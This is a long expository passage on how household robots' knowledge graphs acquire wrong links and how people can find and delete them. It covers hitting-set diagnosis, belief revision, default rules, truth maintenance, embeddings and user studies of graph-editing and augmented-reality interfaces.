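### What a robot can learn by looking

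In their second test, Chernova and colleagues compared the general graph with the robot's own record of where it had seen things. They placed a potted plant and a bowl at random in 20 runs. The plant had three possible places and a 50 per cent chance of being on the office desk. The bowl had seven possible places, each with at most a 20 per cent chance.

The researchers then ran 5,000 simulated trials. In each trial they randomly set aside a quarter of these observations for testing and gave the program a growing number of the others. A prediction counted as correct if the object's true place was among the program's top three. Predictions from the general graph were correct about 60 per cent of the time for both objects. Predictions from the robot's own observations were more accurate than that after 2 sightings of the plant and 11 of the bowl.

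The number of possible places explains much of this difference. Given the odds that the researchers set for the plant, its next place would be one where the robot had already seen it about 38 per cent of the time after one sighting, 59 per cent after two and 73 per cent after three. The bowl has more possible places, and their odds are closer together, so the robot needs more sightings to learn which are most likely. Even then, the three most likely places should contain the bowl only 52 per cent of the time. Scores above 60 per cent are probably partly due to chance in the 20 placements, or to how the program grouped places such as the two drawers. The robot would learn faster in a home where people usually put the bowl back in the same cupboard.

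Chernova and colleagues kept the sightings separate from the graph for the comparison, so the sightings did not correct the graph, and they left merging the two to future work. A robot built this way could learn where the bowl is and still follow a wrong link about containers the first time someone asks for a jug.

Errors about use and material are harder for a robot to discover than errors about location. When it sees a bowl on the counter, it learns where the bowl is without extra effort. To learn that a spoon does not cut bread, it has to try, and then work out whether the failure was due to the tool, the grip or a stale loaf. An apparent success can also mislead it. For example, a glass rinsed with bleach looks clean. A camera may not be able to tell painted metal from plastic.

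Chernova and colleagues therefore asked a person for help with properties and uses. Jäger, Mueller and colleagues (2018) describe the underlying problem in *Towards Robot-Centric Conceptual Knowledge Acquisition*: much of the knowledge taken from sources such as ConceptNet and WordNet has no connection to anything the robot can perceive. If a robot cannot observe whether a fact is true, it will not discover an error by spending more time in the kitchen.

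Even a location error can persist if the robot treats its graph as a description of how the home should be. In *Inferring robot goals from violations of semantic knowledge*, a robot that finds something that violates its stored knowledge makes a goal of changing the world to match. This is useful if the milk is on the table and the graph correctly puts it in the refrigerator. If the graph wrongly puts bananas there too, the robot will move them to the refrigerator whenever it finds them in the fruit bowl, instead of correcting the graph.

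### From a wrong answer to an injury

The possible consequences range from a wrong answer to an injury, but the evidence covers only the milder ones.

| Consequence | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The program lists food as a place to find a bowl | Observed by Chernova and colleagues |
| Wasted search | The robot looks in the refrigerator for a bowl that is in the cabinet | Observed once on a physical robot by Chernova and colleagues |
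| Failed task | The robot tries to dust with a radio | Simulated by Daruna and colleagues with a deliberately corrupted graph |
| Damage | The robot rinses a laptop | Hypothetical |
| Injury | The robot rinses drinking glasses with bleach | Hypothetical |

This order assumes that the robot itself acts on the error. A wrong answer can be as dangerous as a wrong movement if a person relies on it, for example after asking which cleaning products are safe to mix.

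A wrong link could plausibly cause damage or injury, because robot graphs already include hazardous items. The graph that Daruna, Nair and colleagues built for their cleaning robot includes bleach among its 182 objects and *disinfect* among its 34 actions. A wrong link between them and a surface could lead the robot to use bleach where it shouldn't. A precondition check might not prevent this, since the bottle would be in its usual place and easy to grasp.

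None of the robot studies discussed so far describes damage or an injury caused by a wrong link. This is weak evidence that such links are safe, because few of the studies could have caused serious harm. Of the 52 studies in the review by Töberg and colleagues, half were evaluated in simulation and about 37 per cent used a real robot. A simulated robot cannot injure anyone, and researchers usually watch a real one closely. A wrong link could also cause an accident without being recognized as the cause. If a robot ruins a laptop, for example, it is hard to tell which link was responsible unless the robot recorded the links it followed.

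## What deleting a link removes, and what it leaves

A person who corrects a robot usually knows that a conclusion is wrong but not which link produced it. In *Reasoning Systems for Semantic Navigation in Mobile Robots* (2026), a user asked a wheeled robot for a soft drink, and it drove to the kitchen because the soft drink was in the refrigerator there. When the user rejected an answer, the program reasoned again. Rejecting an answer does not identify the link responsible, and several sets of links can lead to the same conclusion.

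### Two routes to one mistake

Suppose a household robot concludes that bleach belongs in the refrigerator. Its graph contains these eight invented links:

- (bleach, is a, liquid)
- (liquid, stored in, refrigerator)
- (bleach, comes in, bottle)
- (bottle, stored in, refrigerator)
- (milk, is a, liquid)
- (ketchup, comes in, bottle)
- (liquid, carried, upright)
- (bottle, opened by, unscrewing)

The program uses inheritance, and it also applies the graph's statements about a container to its contents. It can therefore infer that bleach belongs in the refrigerator either from the link for liquids, because bleach is a liquid, or from the link for bottles, because bleach comes in bottles.

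Someone who sees only the explanation about liquids might delete (liquid, stored in, refrigerator). The robot would still put the bleach in the refrigerator because of the bottle links, and it could no longer infer where to find the milk.

The links on each route form a justification, a set just large enough to produce the conclusion. To remove the conclusion, a person has to delete at least one link from every justification. A set of links that does this is a hitting set, and it is minimal if keeping any one of its links in the graph would preserve the conclusion. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, used hitting sets to find faults in devices. His method collects groups of components that cannot all be working, given the device's observed behavior. Each minimal hitting set of those groups is a possible diagnosis. In his example, a circuit of five logic gates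 gives two wrong outputs. One particular gate could be faulty, or both gates in either of two pairs could be.

Baader, Kriegel and colleagues (2018), in *Making Repairs in Description Logics More Gentle*, describe the same procedure for ontologies, which are collections of formal statements about concepts. A program finds every justification for the unwanted conclusion, then deletes a minimal hitting set. For the bleach, there are four:

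| Links to delete | Correct conclusions lost |
|---|---|
| (bleach, is a, liquid) and (bleach, comes in, bottle) | Carry bleach upright; unscrew the cap to open it |
| (bleach, is a, liquid) and (bottle, stored in, refrigerator) | Carry bleach upright; look for ketchup in the refrigerator |
| (liquid, stored in, refrigerator) and (bleach, comes in, bottle) | Look for milk in the refrigerator; unscrew the cap to open bleach |
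| (liquid, stored in, refrigerator) and (bottle, stored in, refrigerator) | Look for milk in the refrigerator; look for ketchup there |

Deleting either link removes two correct conclusions. In a real kitchen, the robot would also use (liquid, stored in, refrigerator) to find the juice and the cream, so deleting that link would remove more correct conclusions than deleting (bleach, is a, liquid). But deleting (bleach, is a, liquid) may be more dangerous, because the robot could then tip an open bottle of bleach while carrying it.

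A developer can narrow the choice by protecting some links. Baader and colleagues divide an ontology into a fixed part, which might contain carefully hand-written statements, and a repairable part, which might contain statements that a program generated. If the developer put (bleach, is a, liquid) in the fixed part, only the two options that delete (liquid, stored in, refrigerator) would remain.

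The number of options grows quickly with more routes. Ten separate routes of three links each would give 3^10, or 59,049, minimal hitting sets. Buneman, Khanna and Tan studied this problem in databases in *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*. In one of their examples, users can open a file if they belong to a group that shares it, and an administrator wants to stop one user from opening one file without affecting any other access. Deciding whether some set of deletions would work is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. The robot's problem has the same structure, with bleach as the user, liquids and bottles as the groups, and the refrigerator as the file. Most conclusions about a household probably have few enough routes for a program to compare all the options.

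The program also has to find every diagnosis. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that Reiter's algorithm could overlook some, and published a corrected version. In a robot's graph, an overlooked diagnosis could be the correction that does the least damage.

### Giving up as little as possible

Belief revision, a field between philosophy and computer science, studies how to withdraw a belief without losing too many others. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) sets out a theory of this operation, which it calls contraction. After a contraction, the remaining beliefs must no longer imply the withdrawn one, and no belief should be removed unnecessarily. Deleting only (liquid, stored in, refrigerator) fails the first condition, because the conclusion about bleach still follows.

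The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains their method. The method starts from the largest sets of beliefs that do not imply the unwanted one. The bleach example has four such sets, one for each row of the table. A selection rule picks the best sets, and the method keeps only the beliefs that all the picked sets share. The robot loses two links if the rule picks one set, three if it ranks the first two rows equal, and all four links on the two routes if it ranks all four rows equal.

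The selection rule therefore needs a way to rank beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed keeping those with the most explanatory power, so that a person gives up a single fact before a law of nature. This rule works poorly for the bleach, because the general links about liquids and bottles explain the most. The robot would keep those and delete the links for "bleach is a liquid" and "bleach comes in a bottle", which are the two that are simply true.

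Another principle, recovery, requires that adding a withdrawn belief back restores everything lost with it. Recovery resembles the undo button that engineers have requested for correcting a graph, but it does not hold for a store of separate facts like the robot's. If a person deletes two links to withdraw the belief that bleach belongs in the refrigerator, and later tells the robot that it does belong there, the program adds only that fact and the two links stay deleted, so an undo button would need a record of the deletions.

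### Exceptions instead of deletions

None of the four links on the two routes is plainly false. Many liquids and bottles belong in the refrigerator, so a crowd worker might well accept both general links. An audit that rates one link at a time could therefore approve all four links, because the mistake appears only when the program combines them.

One remedy is to weaken a statement instead of deleting it. Baader and colleagues give the example of an ontology in which every professor is employed by a university and enrolled at one, and anyone enrolled at a university is a student. It follows that professors are students. Deleting the statement about professors would also remove the correct conclusion that universities employ them, so Baader and colleagues delete only the part about enrollment. They also prove that a program may have to repeat the weakening, because a weaker statement can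 still combine with others to produce the unwanted conclusion.

A person can't delete only part of a link, but can replace it with a more specific one. Changing (liquid, stored in, refrigerator) to (drink, stored in, refrigerator) excludes bleach and still covers milk, if the graph lists milk as a drink. But the new link also covers coffee, which many people keep in a cupboard.

A more flexible remedy is to treat the general link as a default, a statement that holds "in all but a few exceptional circumstances", as Sridharan and Mota (2022), in *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics*, put it. A program applies a default until it has a reason not to, so a new fact can take away an earlier conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) explains how to write these rules in answer set programming,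 a language for logical reasoning. A rule for the bleach could look like this:

`stored_in(X, refrigerator) ← liquid(X), not cleaning_product(X)`

Under this rule, a liquid belongs in the refrigerator unless the program can show that it is a cleaning product. The rule for bottles needs the same exception, or the robot will still use it to conclude that bleach belongs in the refrigerator. With both exceptions in place, adding (bleach, is a, cleaning product) prevents that conclusion and keeps every correct conclusion in the table. The graph still needs another link to show where the bleach does belong.

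In the rule, "not" means only that the program has no evidence that something is true. *Knowledge Representation and Interactive Learning of Domain Knowledge for Human-Robot Interaction* (Sridharan and Meadows, 2018) distinguishes between believing that something is false and not believing that it is true. If nobody has recorded that drain cleaner is a cleaning product, the robot will put it next to the milk. A safer rule would admit only things that the program can show to be food or drink.

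Roboticists already use defaults to find objects. Sridharan and Meadows encode the rule that books are usually in the library and otherwise in the office, except for cookbooks, which are in the kitchen. In *REBA* (2015), Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that looks for a textbook in the main library. If a thorough search fails, the robot concludes that this book was never there and tries the auxiliary library, the next most likely place. It still applies the default to other textbooks. The team tested the system in simulation and on a physical robot that found and moved objects indoors, and they report that it coped when defaults did not hold. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) builds on this approach, using non-monotonic reasoning for planning and diagnosis.

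Unlike with the missing textbook, the robot gets no sign that anything is wrong with the bleach. Once the robot has put the bottle in the refrigerator, it will find the bottle there the next time it looks, as the default predicts. A person therefore has to supply the exception. Writing such rules usually takes expertise, although *LLMs as ASP Programmers* reports that recent language models can write and correct them without human help.

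Exceptions work poorly when there are too many of them. A home may contain more liquids like shampoo, olive oil and paint than liquids like milk and juice. The default is then wrong more often than right, and a person should delete it or make it more specific.

### Recording the reasons for a conclusion

A program can predict the effect of a deletion if it has recorded what each conclusion depends on. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a system that attaches justifications to facts. When a belief changes, the system re-examines every belief that depends on it.

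These records are especially useful if the robot saves its conclusions. A program might store its conclusion about where bleach belongs as a new link, (bleach, stored in, refrigerator), to save time later. A person could then delete all four links on the two routes, and the robot would still put the bleach in the refrigerator because the saved link remained. A truth maintenance system would detect that the saved link had lost its support, and the program would stop using it.

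de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, went further by labeling each conclusion with every set of assumptions under which it holds. The label for the bleach conclusion would contain two sets, the pair of links about liquids and the pair about bottles. Deleting (liquid, stored in, refrigerator) cancels one set, and the other shows that the conclusion still stands. A correction tool could display this before the person confirms the deletion.

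De Kleer's system also records sets of assumptions that contradict one another, so the program can avoid them later. Suppose a person says that bleach does not belong in the refrigerator. The program could mark the two links about liquids as incompatible with each other, and likewise the two about bottles. It would delete nothing, and the robot could still infer where to find milk and how to carry bleach, because neither conclusion uses both links of a pair. But a plan for putting away the shopping might need both conclusions, and the program would reject it because together they depend on both links about liquids. A default with an exception avoids this problem.

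### Deleting from a graph and from a trained model

A path-search program reads the graph again for each request, so a deletion takes effect at the next one. Deleting a link does not change the numbers in an embedding, because they were computed from the graph beforehand.

Suppose the graph contained (bleach, stored in, refrigerator) when a developer trained an embedding on it. On the kind of map described earlier, suppose *milk* is at (1, 3), *refrigerator* is at (4, 3), and *stored in* is the step (3, 0). The step takes *milk* exactly to *refrigerator*, for a score of 0. It takes *bleach* from (1.1, 2.8) to (4.1, 2.8), for a score of about −0.22, so a model with a threshold of −0.5 accepts the bleach link. Deleting that link from the graph doesn't change its score.

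Even retraining without the deleted link may not be enough. It might place *bleach* at (1.3, 2.7), where bleach scores about −0.42 and still passes. Bleach is linked to *liquid* and *bottle*, as are things that do belong in the refrigerator, and these shared links tend to keep it near them on the map. A deleted link is also absent from the training data in the same way as one that nobody ever entered, so the embedding may supply either.

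A stronger correction is to keep the link in the training data with the label "false". Training might then move *bleach* to (2, 1.5), where the link scores about −1.80 and the model rejects it. But the move also changes the score of every other link that involves bleach, and some correct ones may fall below the threshold. Checking the model's answers against a list of rejected links works immediately, but it blocks only the links on the list.

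Deleting a wrong link also leaves the graph without the correct one. In *Correcting Knowledge Base Assertions*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) note that programs often just delete the errors they detect, and propose a way to replace them. If a link states that the footballer Sergio Agüero plays for Manchester United, their program looks for related names, such as Manchester City. It scores each possible replacement, partly with an embedding, and checks it against patterns in the rest of the graph. If no replacement is likely enough, the program reports that it found none. Chen and colleagues warn that embeddings can be unreliable on noisy or sparse graphs, so a person should probably approve any replacement before a robot acts on it.

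### When a deleted link returns

If someone deletes a link only from the robot's copy of a graph, the link returns the next time a program loads the source. ConceptNet's blocklist prevents this, and a robot's developer can keep a similar list of deleted links. Because ConceptNet no longer seems to change, a wrong link from it should return in exactly the same words, which makes it easy to block. If a language model writes the graph, the next version might reword a deleted link, for example as (bleach, kept in, fridge), and a list of exact links would miss it.

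Developers can also correct the program that creates the links. Chen and colleagues cite work on DBpedia, a graph made from Wikipedia, in which researchers corrected some errors during construction by refining the rules that turn Wikipedia's data into links. This approach suits repeated errors, such as the one that probably produced (desk, is a, school), but not household preferences. One family's habit of keeping coffee in the pantry doesn't justify changing the graph for everyone.

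The program should also record that bleach does not belong in the refrigerator. A new version of the source might add (bleach, is a, perishable product) and (perishable product, stored in, refrigerator), which would create a third route to the rejected conclusion. A list of deleted links would not block it, because both links are new. With the rejection on record, the program can check for that conclusion after every import and alert a person before the robot next puts the shopping away.

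## Interfaces for finding and deleting links, and reports of their use

A person who wants to delete a wrong link must first find it among thousands of others. Engineers at the Honda Research Institute Europe and a partner university built an interface that starts from the robot's answer and displays the links that led to it. *A User Interface for Sense-making of the Reasoning Process* (Wang, Deigmoeller and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works and what five engineers reported after using it for three weeks. In the clearest case, an engineer traced a silly answer to a single link and deleted it, and the mistake did not come back.

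### From a typed question to the delete key

The interface is part of the question-answering system that Deigmoeller and colleagues built from WordNet's hierarchy and action patterns extracted from ConceptNet. The robot exists only in the VirtualHome simulator, where the team added a room with the dimensions of their lab. It can go to a place, bring an object and answer questions about what is where. The engineers used to investigate a wrong answer by opening the simulator, several text consoles and a separate program for browsing the graph. The interface combines all of these on one web page, which they can open on any computer or tablet in the lab.

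Suppose the user types "where is something to drink?" into the chat box. The process then runs as follows:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a sequence of function calls. Each function looks up one kind of thing, such as objects or locations.
2. The first function receives "something" as the object and "drink" as the action, and returns the matching objects in the home.
3. The second function receives those objects and returns their locations, which are the kitchen, the fridge and the dinner table.
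4. The graph view displays each function as a bar, together with its inputs and outputs. When the user clicks on a bar, it expands to show the part of the graph that the function searched, with the path it used in red.
5. The user selects a link and presses the delete key. The program removes the link from the database and leaves it out of later answers.

For a carton of juice, the red path runs from the instance to the concept *juice* and then up through *foodstuff*, *food*, *substance* and *matter* to *something*. Another part of the path joins *juice* to *drink*. Almost any object in the home could reach *something* through a similar chain of links, so the juice is selected almost entirely because of its link to *drink*. One wrong link to *drink* or *eat* may therefore be enough to put an object on the list.

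The user can also switch to two other views. The camera view shows what the robot sees and highlights the objects under discussion. If the user types "go to the table", the robot asks whether to go to the one in the kitchen or the living room, and the interface highlights the table. The map view is a simplified 3D model of the home with the graph floating above it. Each instance appears at the position of the real object. These views help the user check whether the graph matches the home. One engineer used them to find objects whose attributes in the graph differed from those in the simulator.

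### The fork

One of the engineers asked the robot, "Where is something to eat?" It answered that there was a fork on the dining room table and salmon in the fridge. He expanded the graph view and followed the links from the fork back to the action of eating, where he found a link between *eat* and *fork*. This link meant that the program treated forks as edible. He deleted it, and the robot did not mention the fork again.

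Wang and colleagues do not say how the link got into the graph, so any explanation is a guess. It may have come from a true statement that a fork is used for eating. An action pattern should record the fork as the tool and the food as the object, but a phrase like "used for eating" doesn't include a food, and a program could have stored the fork as the thing eaten. Alternatively, the graph may have correctly recorded the fork as a tool, and the function that searched for food may have accepted anything connected to *eat*.

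The engineer was right to delete the fact if the graph listed the fork as food, since the fact was then false. But if the graph listed the fork as a tool, he deleted a true one, and the robot might no longer suggest a fork to someone who asks what to eat spaghetti with. The fault would then be in the function, so the same mistake could return as soon as somebody put a spoon on the table. He could have tested this by asking the robot which tools are used for eating, before and after the deletion, but the paper mentions no such test.

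The fork error was easy to catch because the robot named the fork in its answer, and everyone knows that forks are not food. Deleting one link fixed the error, but would not have if other links had led to the same conclusion. Missing links are harder to notice. If the graph had no link between *salmon* and *eat*, the robot would have left the salmon out of its answer, and there would have been no red path to follow. The interface also could not add links. Wang and colleagues left that for later work, along with merging action patterns.

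### Mistakes that deleting a link would not fix

Most of the other problems the engineers reported were software faults. One engineer told the robot to bring a key to the kitchen, which it did. When he asked where the key was, it gave two locations. He looked at the map, asked how many keys were in each room, and found that the program had created a second instance of the key when the key moved. He could have deleted the extra instance, but the program would probably have created another the next time something moved.

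Another engineer noticed from the display that the program had called the wrong function, and three found functions that returned incorrect output. Some mistakes happened earlier, when the parser processed the question incorrectly, and several engineers wanted the interface to show that step too. They liked being able to ask the robot follow-up questions, which the paper compares to debugging in natural language. They sometimes had to go back to the console or the database, though.

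These cases matter if ordinary users will use the interface. An engineer who sees two keys suspects the program and can repair it, but someone who has only a delete key might remove a correct link because that makes the wrong answer go away.

### Clutter and accidental deletions

The engineers valued the delete function but complained that the graph looked chaotic when a function returned many nodes, and that they had to rearrange it by hand. Rearranging it must have been tedious, because the layout program pulls nodes towards the center and pushes overlapping ones apart, so it moves a node again as soon as the user lets go. The engineers suggested arranging the nodes in layers, with general concepts above specific ones. They also wanted to click on an object and see its links highlighted.

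A more serious complaint was that the delete key took effect at once and could not be reversed. Engineers sometimes deleted the wrong link. At other times they wanted to see how a link affected the robot's answer, and the only way to find out was to delete it. They asked for a confirmation button or a recovery button. Confirmation would prevent some mistakes, but it would not help someone testing a deletion, who would still need to get the link back.

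Saxena and colleagues can rebuild RoboBrain, the large graph built at Cornell and Stanford, after a failure or after a malicious source has corrupted it, because they keep the incoming information and users' feedback in one database and build the graph from it. Rebuilding is useful after major damage, but it is a lot of work if only one link needs to be restored.

A preview would suit the engineers better. *MOMO* (2026) describes an interface for adjusting a robot's movements that lets the user compare the original and changed movements side by side before the robot moves. A graph interface could similarly run a set of earlier questions with and without the selected link and list the answers that change. If deleting the fork link also removed forks from the list of tools for eating, the engineer would see that before confirming the deletion.

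The report on Honda's interface draws on only five engineers, all men aged 35 to 45. They used the interface while working on the system itself, so they knew much more about it than a householder would. Wang and colleagues interviewed them and collected comments they had posted voluntarily on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. People are more likely to post about a memorable success like the fork than about an hour of fruitless searching. Nobody counted how many wrong links the engineers found, how many they missed or how many correct ones they deleted, and nobody compared the interface with the old consoles. The fork shows that an expert can correct a robot's answer in this way, at least in simulation, but not how often it works or how long it takes.

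### What the robot would lose without these links

A developer could discard all the extracted knowledge instead of looking for wrong links. The 321-question test by Deigmoeller and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how much performance would be lost on each type of question.

| Type of question | Example | Number | Correct without extracted links | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Where is something to drink? | 51 | 76% | 80% |
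| Counting | How many apples are on the table? | 96 | 92% | 92% |
| Listing | What tool can I use to cut an orange? | 44 | 71% | 90% |
| Existence | Is there something to eat in the fridge? | 130 | 73% | 100% |
| All questions | | 321 | 77% | 91% |

The overall figures are slightly lower than the question-weighted averages of about 79 and 93 per cent, but the gain is about 14 points either way. Counting questions did not benefit because they name the object and the place directly, so answering them does not require information about what anything is for. About three-quarters of the additional correct answers came from existence questions.

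Wrong links are also least likely to produce wrong answers to existence questions. If there is bread on the table next to the fork, "yes" is the right answer to "Is there something to eat on the table?", even if the program counts the fork as food. The error shows up only when nothing on the table is edible. Location questions expose more of these errors, because the researchers compared all the system's answers with all the correct ones, so an extra location would lower the score. Wrong links may partly explain why the score for locating was only 80 per cent, but the paper does not break down the mistakes.

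For this set of questions, the extracted links did far more good than harm, even without a systematic cleanup, since discarding them all would lower the score by 14 points. Deleting one link would affect only the few questions that depend on it. The test does not measure how much a cleanup would add, because Deigmoeller and colleagues did not compare the graph before and after correction. They also used a single home and wrote the questions themselves.

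### Looking for errors before the robot makes a mistake

Honda's interface is most useful after the robot has given a wrong answer. Waiting for an error is acceptable when the robot might list a fork as food, but not when it might rinse glasses with bleach. Some other interfaces let people check the graph in advance.

RoboBrain accepts feedback at three levels. Users can approve or disapprove of a concept on its website, add or delete nodes and links in the graph viewer, or give physical feedback directly on a robot. The feedback can change the graph itself or the belief attached to a node or link. If feedback lowers a belief instead of deleting a link, one person's mistake need not remove a correct fact.

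The simplest level of feedback is also the least informative, because disapproving of the concept *fork* doesn't identify its link to *eat* as the problem. Physical feedback, such as stopping a robot's arm, similarly shows that something is wrong but not which fact to change. Only the graph viewer lets a person point to the faulty link, but that person must understand a graph in which many nodes represent images or numerical features.

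Saxena and colleagues tested whether robots planned better paths and followed instructions better when they could draw on knowledge from several sources. They did not measure whether users' feedback made RoboBrain more accurate, and they list learning from that feedback among their ongoing work.

*CleanGraph* (Bikaun, Stewart and Liu, 2024) describes a more recent website designed specifically for cleaning graphs, though not those used by robots. A user uploads a list of links and works through them without writing code. The site divides the graph into small pieces, each centered on one node, and splits large pieces into pages, so a node with 12 links might take up three pages with at most five links on each. This avoids the clutter that bothered Honda's engineers. The user can correct, delete or reverse a link, merge two nodes that represent the same thing, and mark items as reviewed.

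Developers can connect error detectors, such as those described earlier. The detectors' warnings appear next to the suspect nodes and links, sometimes with a suggested correction that the user can accept or reject.

The time a person needs to review a whole graph depends on its size. At an assumed ten seconds per link, one person could check Honda's 5,887 action patterns in about 16 hours. The roughly three million ConceptNet links that do not come from Wiktionary would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Bikaun and colleagues intend the tool for smaller graphs and list better performance on large ones as future work.

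CleanGraph also has a drawback for robots, because it removes any node that a deletion leaves without links. If the only link for chopsticks were the wrong one (chopsticks, is a, food), deleting it would also delete *chopsticks*, and the robot would have no concept for the pair its camera detects on the table. A robot's developer would probably prefer to keep the node and ask someone to add the right link.

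The tool does not support queries either, so a user cannot ask where to find food and then follow the links that led to the answer. Bikaun and colleagues compare its features with those of other graph software but report no user tests, so there is no evidence yet that people find more errors with it than with a spreadsheet.

### Screens for people who are not engineers

Most people who might own a robot have never seen a knowledge graph. In *Patterns for Representing Knowledge Graphs to Communicate Situational Knowledge of Service Robots* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai studied how such people would lay one out. They gave 12 students who knew little about knowledge graphs a set of hexagonal cards, each representing a node, and asked them to arrange the cards to explain what a robot knew in a particular situation. The situations took place in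 homes, offices and care centers for the elderly.

The students arranged the cards around a sequence of actions, a timeline, a set of relationships or a map. Many of them sorted the cards into trees, with broad categories branching into narrower ones. Honda's engineers asked for a similar layout, so both beginners and experts seem to find trees easier to read than a loose network of nodes.

The researchers then used these layouts to design screens for a robot that gave tours of their lab. Ten other people took the tour and looked up information on the robot's screen, while a researcher secretly controlled the robot. On a scale from −3 to 3, the ten participants rated the screens an average of 2.1 for being easy to learn and 1.9 for usefulness. The averages were lower for how easily they could find what they wanted (0.8) and for how well the screens helped them understand the robot (0.7),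 though opinions on how well the screens helped them understand it varied widely.

Four of the ten found the menus too deep. Others were confused when a series of links led them back to information they had already seen. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend removing such loops from the display and organizing the information as a tree. They also recommend replacing technical names with familiar ones, because students in the card study had struggled with labels such as "faces detected".

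These recommendations are for reading the graph, which is all the screens allowed. Someone who edits it may need to see some of the complexity that a tree hides. For example, a tree that shows bleach only under *liquid* would be easy to read, but a user could overlook the route to the refrigerator through *bottle*. One solution would be to start with the simple tree and show every route to a conclusion when the user selects a link to delete.

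### Correcting a robot through a headset

An augmented-reality headset can display a robot's knowledge next to the robot and the objects it is handling. *Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used one to correct a physical robot that opened medicine bottles. The robot's graph contained actions instead of everyday facts. Some nodes represented steps to perform in order, such as grasping the lid, twisting it and pulling it off. Others represented alternatives, and the robot chose among them using stored probabilities.

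A program had learned this graph from 20 recordings of people's hands opening bottles. The recordings showed how the hands moved but not how hard they pressed. The graph therefore lacked the downward push that opens a child-safety lock, and the robot usually failed on bottles that had one.

Through the headset, a user could watch the robot choose each step and see arrows representing the force of its gripper. When the robot twisted a locked lid, the arrows showed that it was barely pressing down. The user created the missing action by dragging a virtual gripper downwards, then added it to the graph as an alternative to twisting. The arrows also showed that two stored actions, *grasp* and *pinch*, were the same for this robot, so the user deleted *pinch*.

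| Bottle | Success before the changes | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no safety lock | 90% | 80% |
| 2, safety lock | 30% | 90% |
| 3, safety lock | 20% | 70% |
| 4, safety lock | 20% | 70% |

This is good evidence that a person can improve a robot's behavior by editing a readable graph. It provides little evidence about deleting wrong links, because the improvement came from the new push, and *pinch* was redundant, not wrong. Liu and colleagues do not report how many times the robot tried each bottle. All the rates are multiples of ten, so it may have tried each one ten times, in which case the decline for the first bottle amounts to one attempt. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether people outside the project could diagnose the problem and make the same changes.

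A later version of the work, *Patching interpretable And-Or-Graph knowledge representation using augmented reality* (2021), added psychological experiments in which explanations based on the graph inspired more trust than other kinds. More trust helps only if the graph is right, because a person who trusts the robot's explanation too readily may be less likely to look for a wrong link.

*Explainable Human-Robot Training and Cooperation with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023), also from Honda, demonstrates a headset system for users with no technical background. The user teaches the robot a kitchen task by performing it with virtual objects, and labels show which objects and actions the robot has recognized. The robot then asks whether the lesson applies to similar things. After watching someone heat milk in a microwave, for example, it might ask whether water can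 be heated there too. The robot adds the user's yes or no to its knowledge, and the user doesn't have to look at a graph.

Before the robot carries out a new task, a virtual copy of it acts out the plan for the user to approve or correct. This could catch a wrong link before it causes damage. Someone who saw the virtual robot rinse a laptop would stop it without knowing why the program had chosen that action. But correcting the plan does not necessarily correct the link, which the program could use again in another plan. The paper presents demonstrations and does not measure how many errors users catch.

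*Train your robot in AR* (2025) describes a test of a version of this system with 33 people at Honda's institute. They could use the headset whenever they liked over about 13 weeks, mostly without supervision. They demonstrated 164 skills and answered 463 of the robot's questions. On the whole they found the system engaging, understandable and trustworthy, but only 16 came back for a second session, and two of those for a third.

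The robot learned rather little. The researchers scored its knowledge from 0 to 1 against a list of everything it could have learned about the virtual kitchen. The average after the first session was 0.25, and the best was 0.5. Twenty participants made 84 requests for the robot to prepare food, and it successfully acted out a plan for about 23 per cent of them. In more than half of the cases it had no plan because it had not learned anything general enough to apply. The knowledge score gave missing knowledge more weight than wrong knowledge, so it is a poor measure of how many false facts people taught the robot.

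Yes-or-no questions leave no room for a participant's reservations. When the robot asked whether a microwave could be used to heat an egg, one participant answered yes but commented that they would not have recommended it. An egg heated in its shell can burst, so the robot may have acquired a link that is true but a bad basis for action. A better interface would let people confirm that an action is possible while advising against it.

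Other participants complained that the headset lost track of their hands, or that the robot gave no reason when it failed to find a plan. If the robot reported, for example, that it had no record of an appliance for heating pizza, the user would know what to teach it.

### Typing a correction instead of clicking

Clicking links one by one is slow if there are many to correct. *Natural Language Interaction for Editing Visual Knowledge Graphs* (Shahriari, Ragan and Ruiz, 2025) compared clicking with two ways of typing changes. Participants looked at a photograph and a small graph meant to describe it, and corrected the graph to match. One group used menus and the mouse. Another typed commands such as "Rename X to Y". A third could type commands or describe the scene, for example "person is wearing a hat", and a language model updated the graph.

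The analysis covered 76 computing students, each of whom worked on 24 graphs. Those who could write freely made changes fastest, those restricted to commands came second, and those who clicked were slowest. The difference between free writing and clicking was very large, at 2.3 standard deviations. It was largest when participants started with an empty graph and smaller when they had errors to correct. Even in the group that could write freely, about half the entries were short commands, which participants tended to use for editing existing information.

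The experiment favored typing. One typed sentence could make several changes, while each click made only one, and Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated typing's advantage. They also subtracted the language model's response time, about 2.4 seconds per entry. Typing is unlikely to be faster than pressing Honda's delete key when the user wants to delete a single link that is already selected.

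The experiment also left out the hardest part of correcting a robot, which is finding the error. The graphs had at most eight nodes, and the photograph showed what was true. Someone looking for the reason behind a robot's answer may have to search a far larger graph, with no picture to show which link is wrong. The researchers measured speed by counting changes, whether or not they were right, although they excluded participants who did poorly on a sample of the graphs. Still, the results suggest that people can use such an interface with few slips, since participants who typed their changes used the undo command in only 2.8 per cent of trials.

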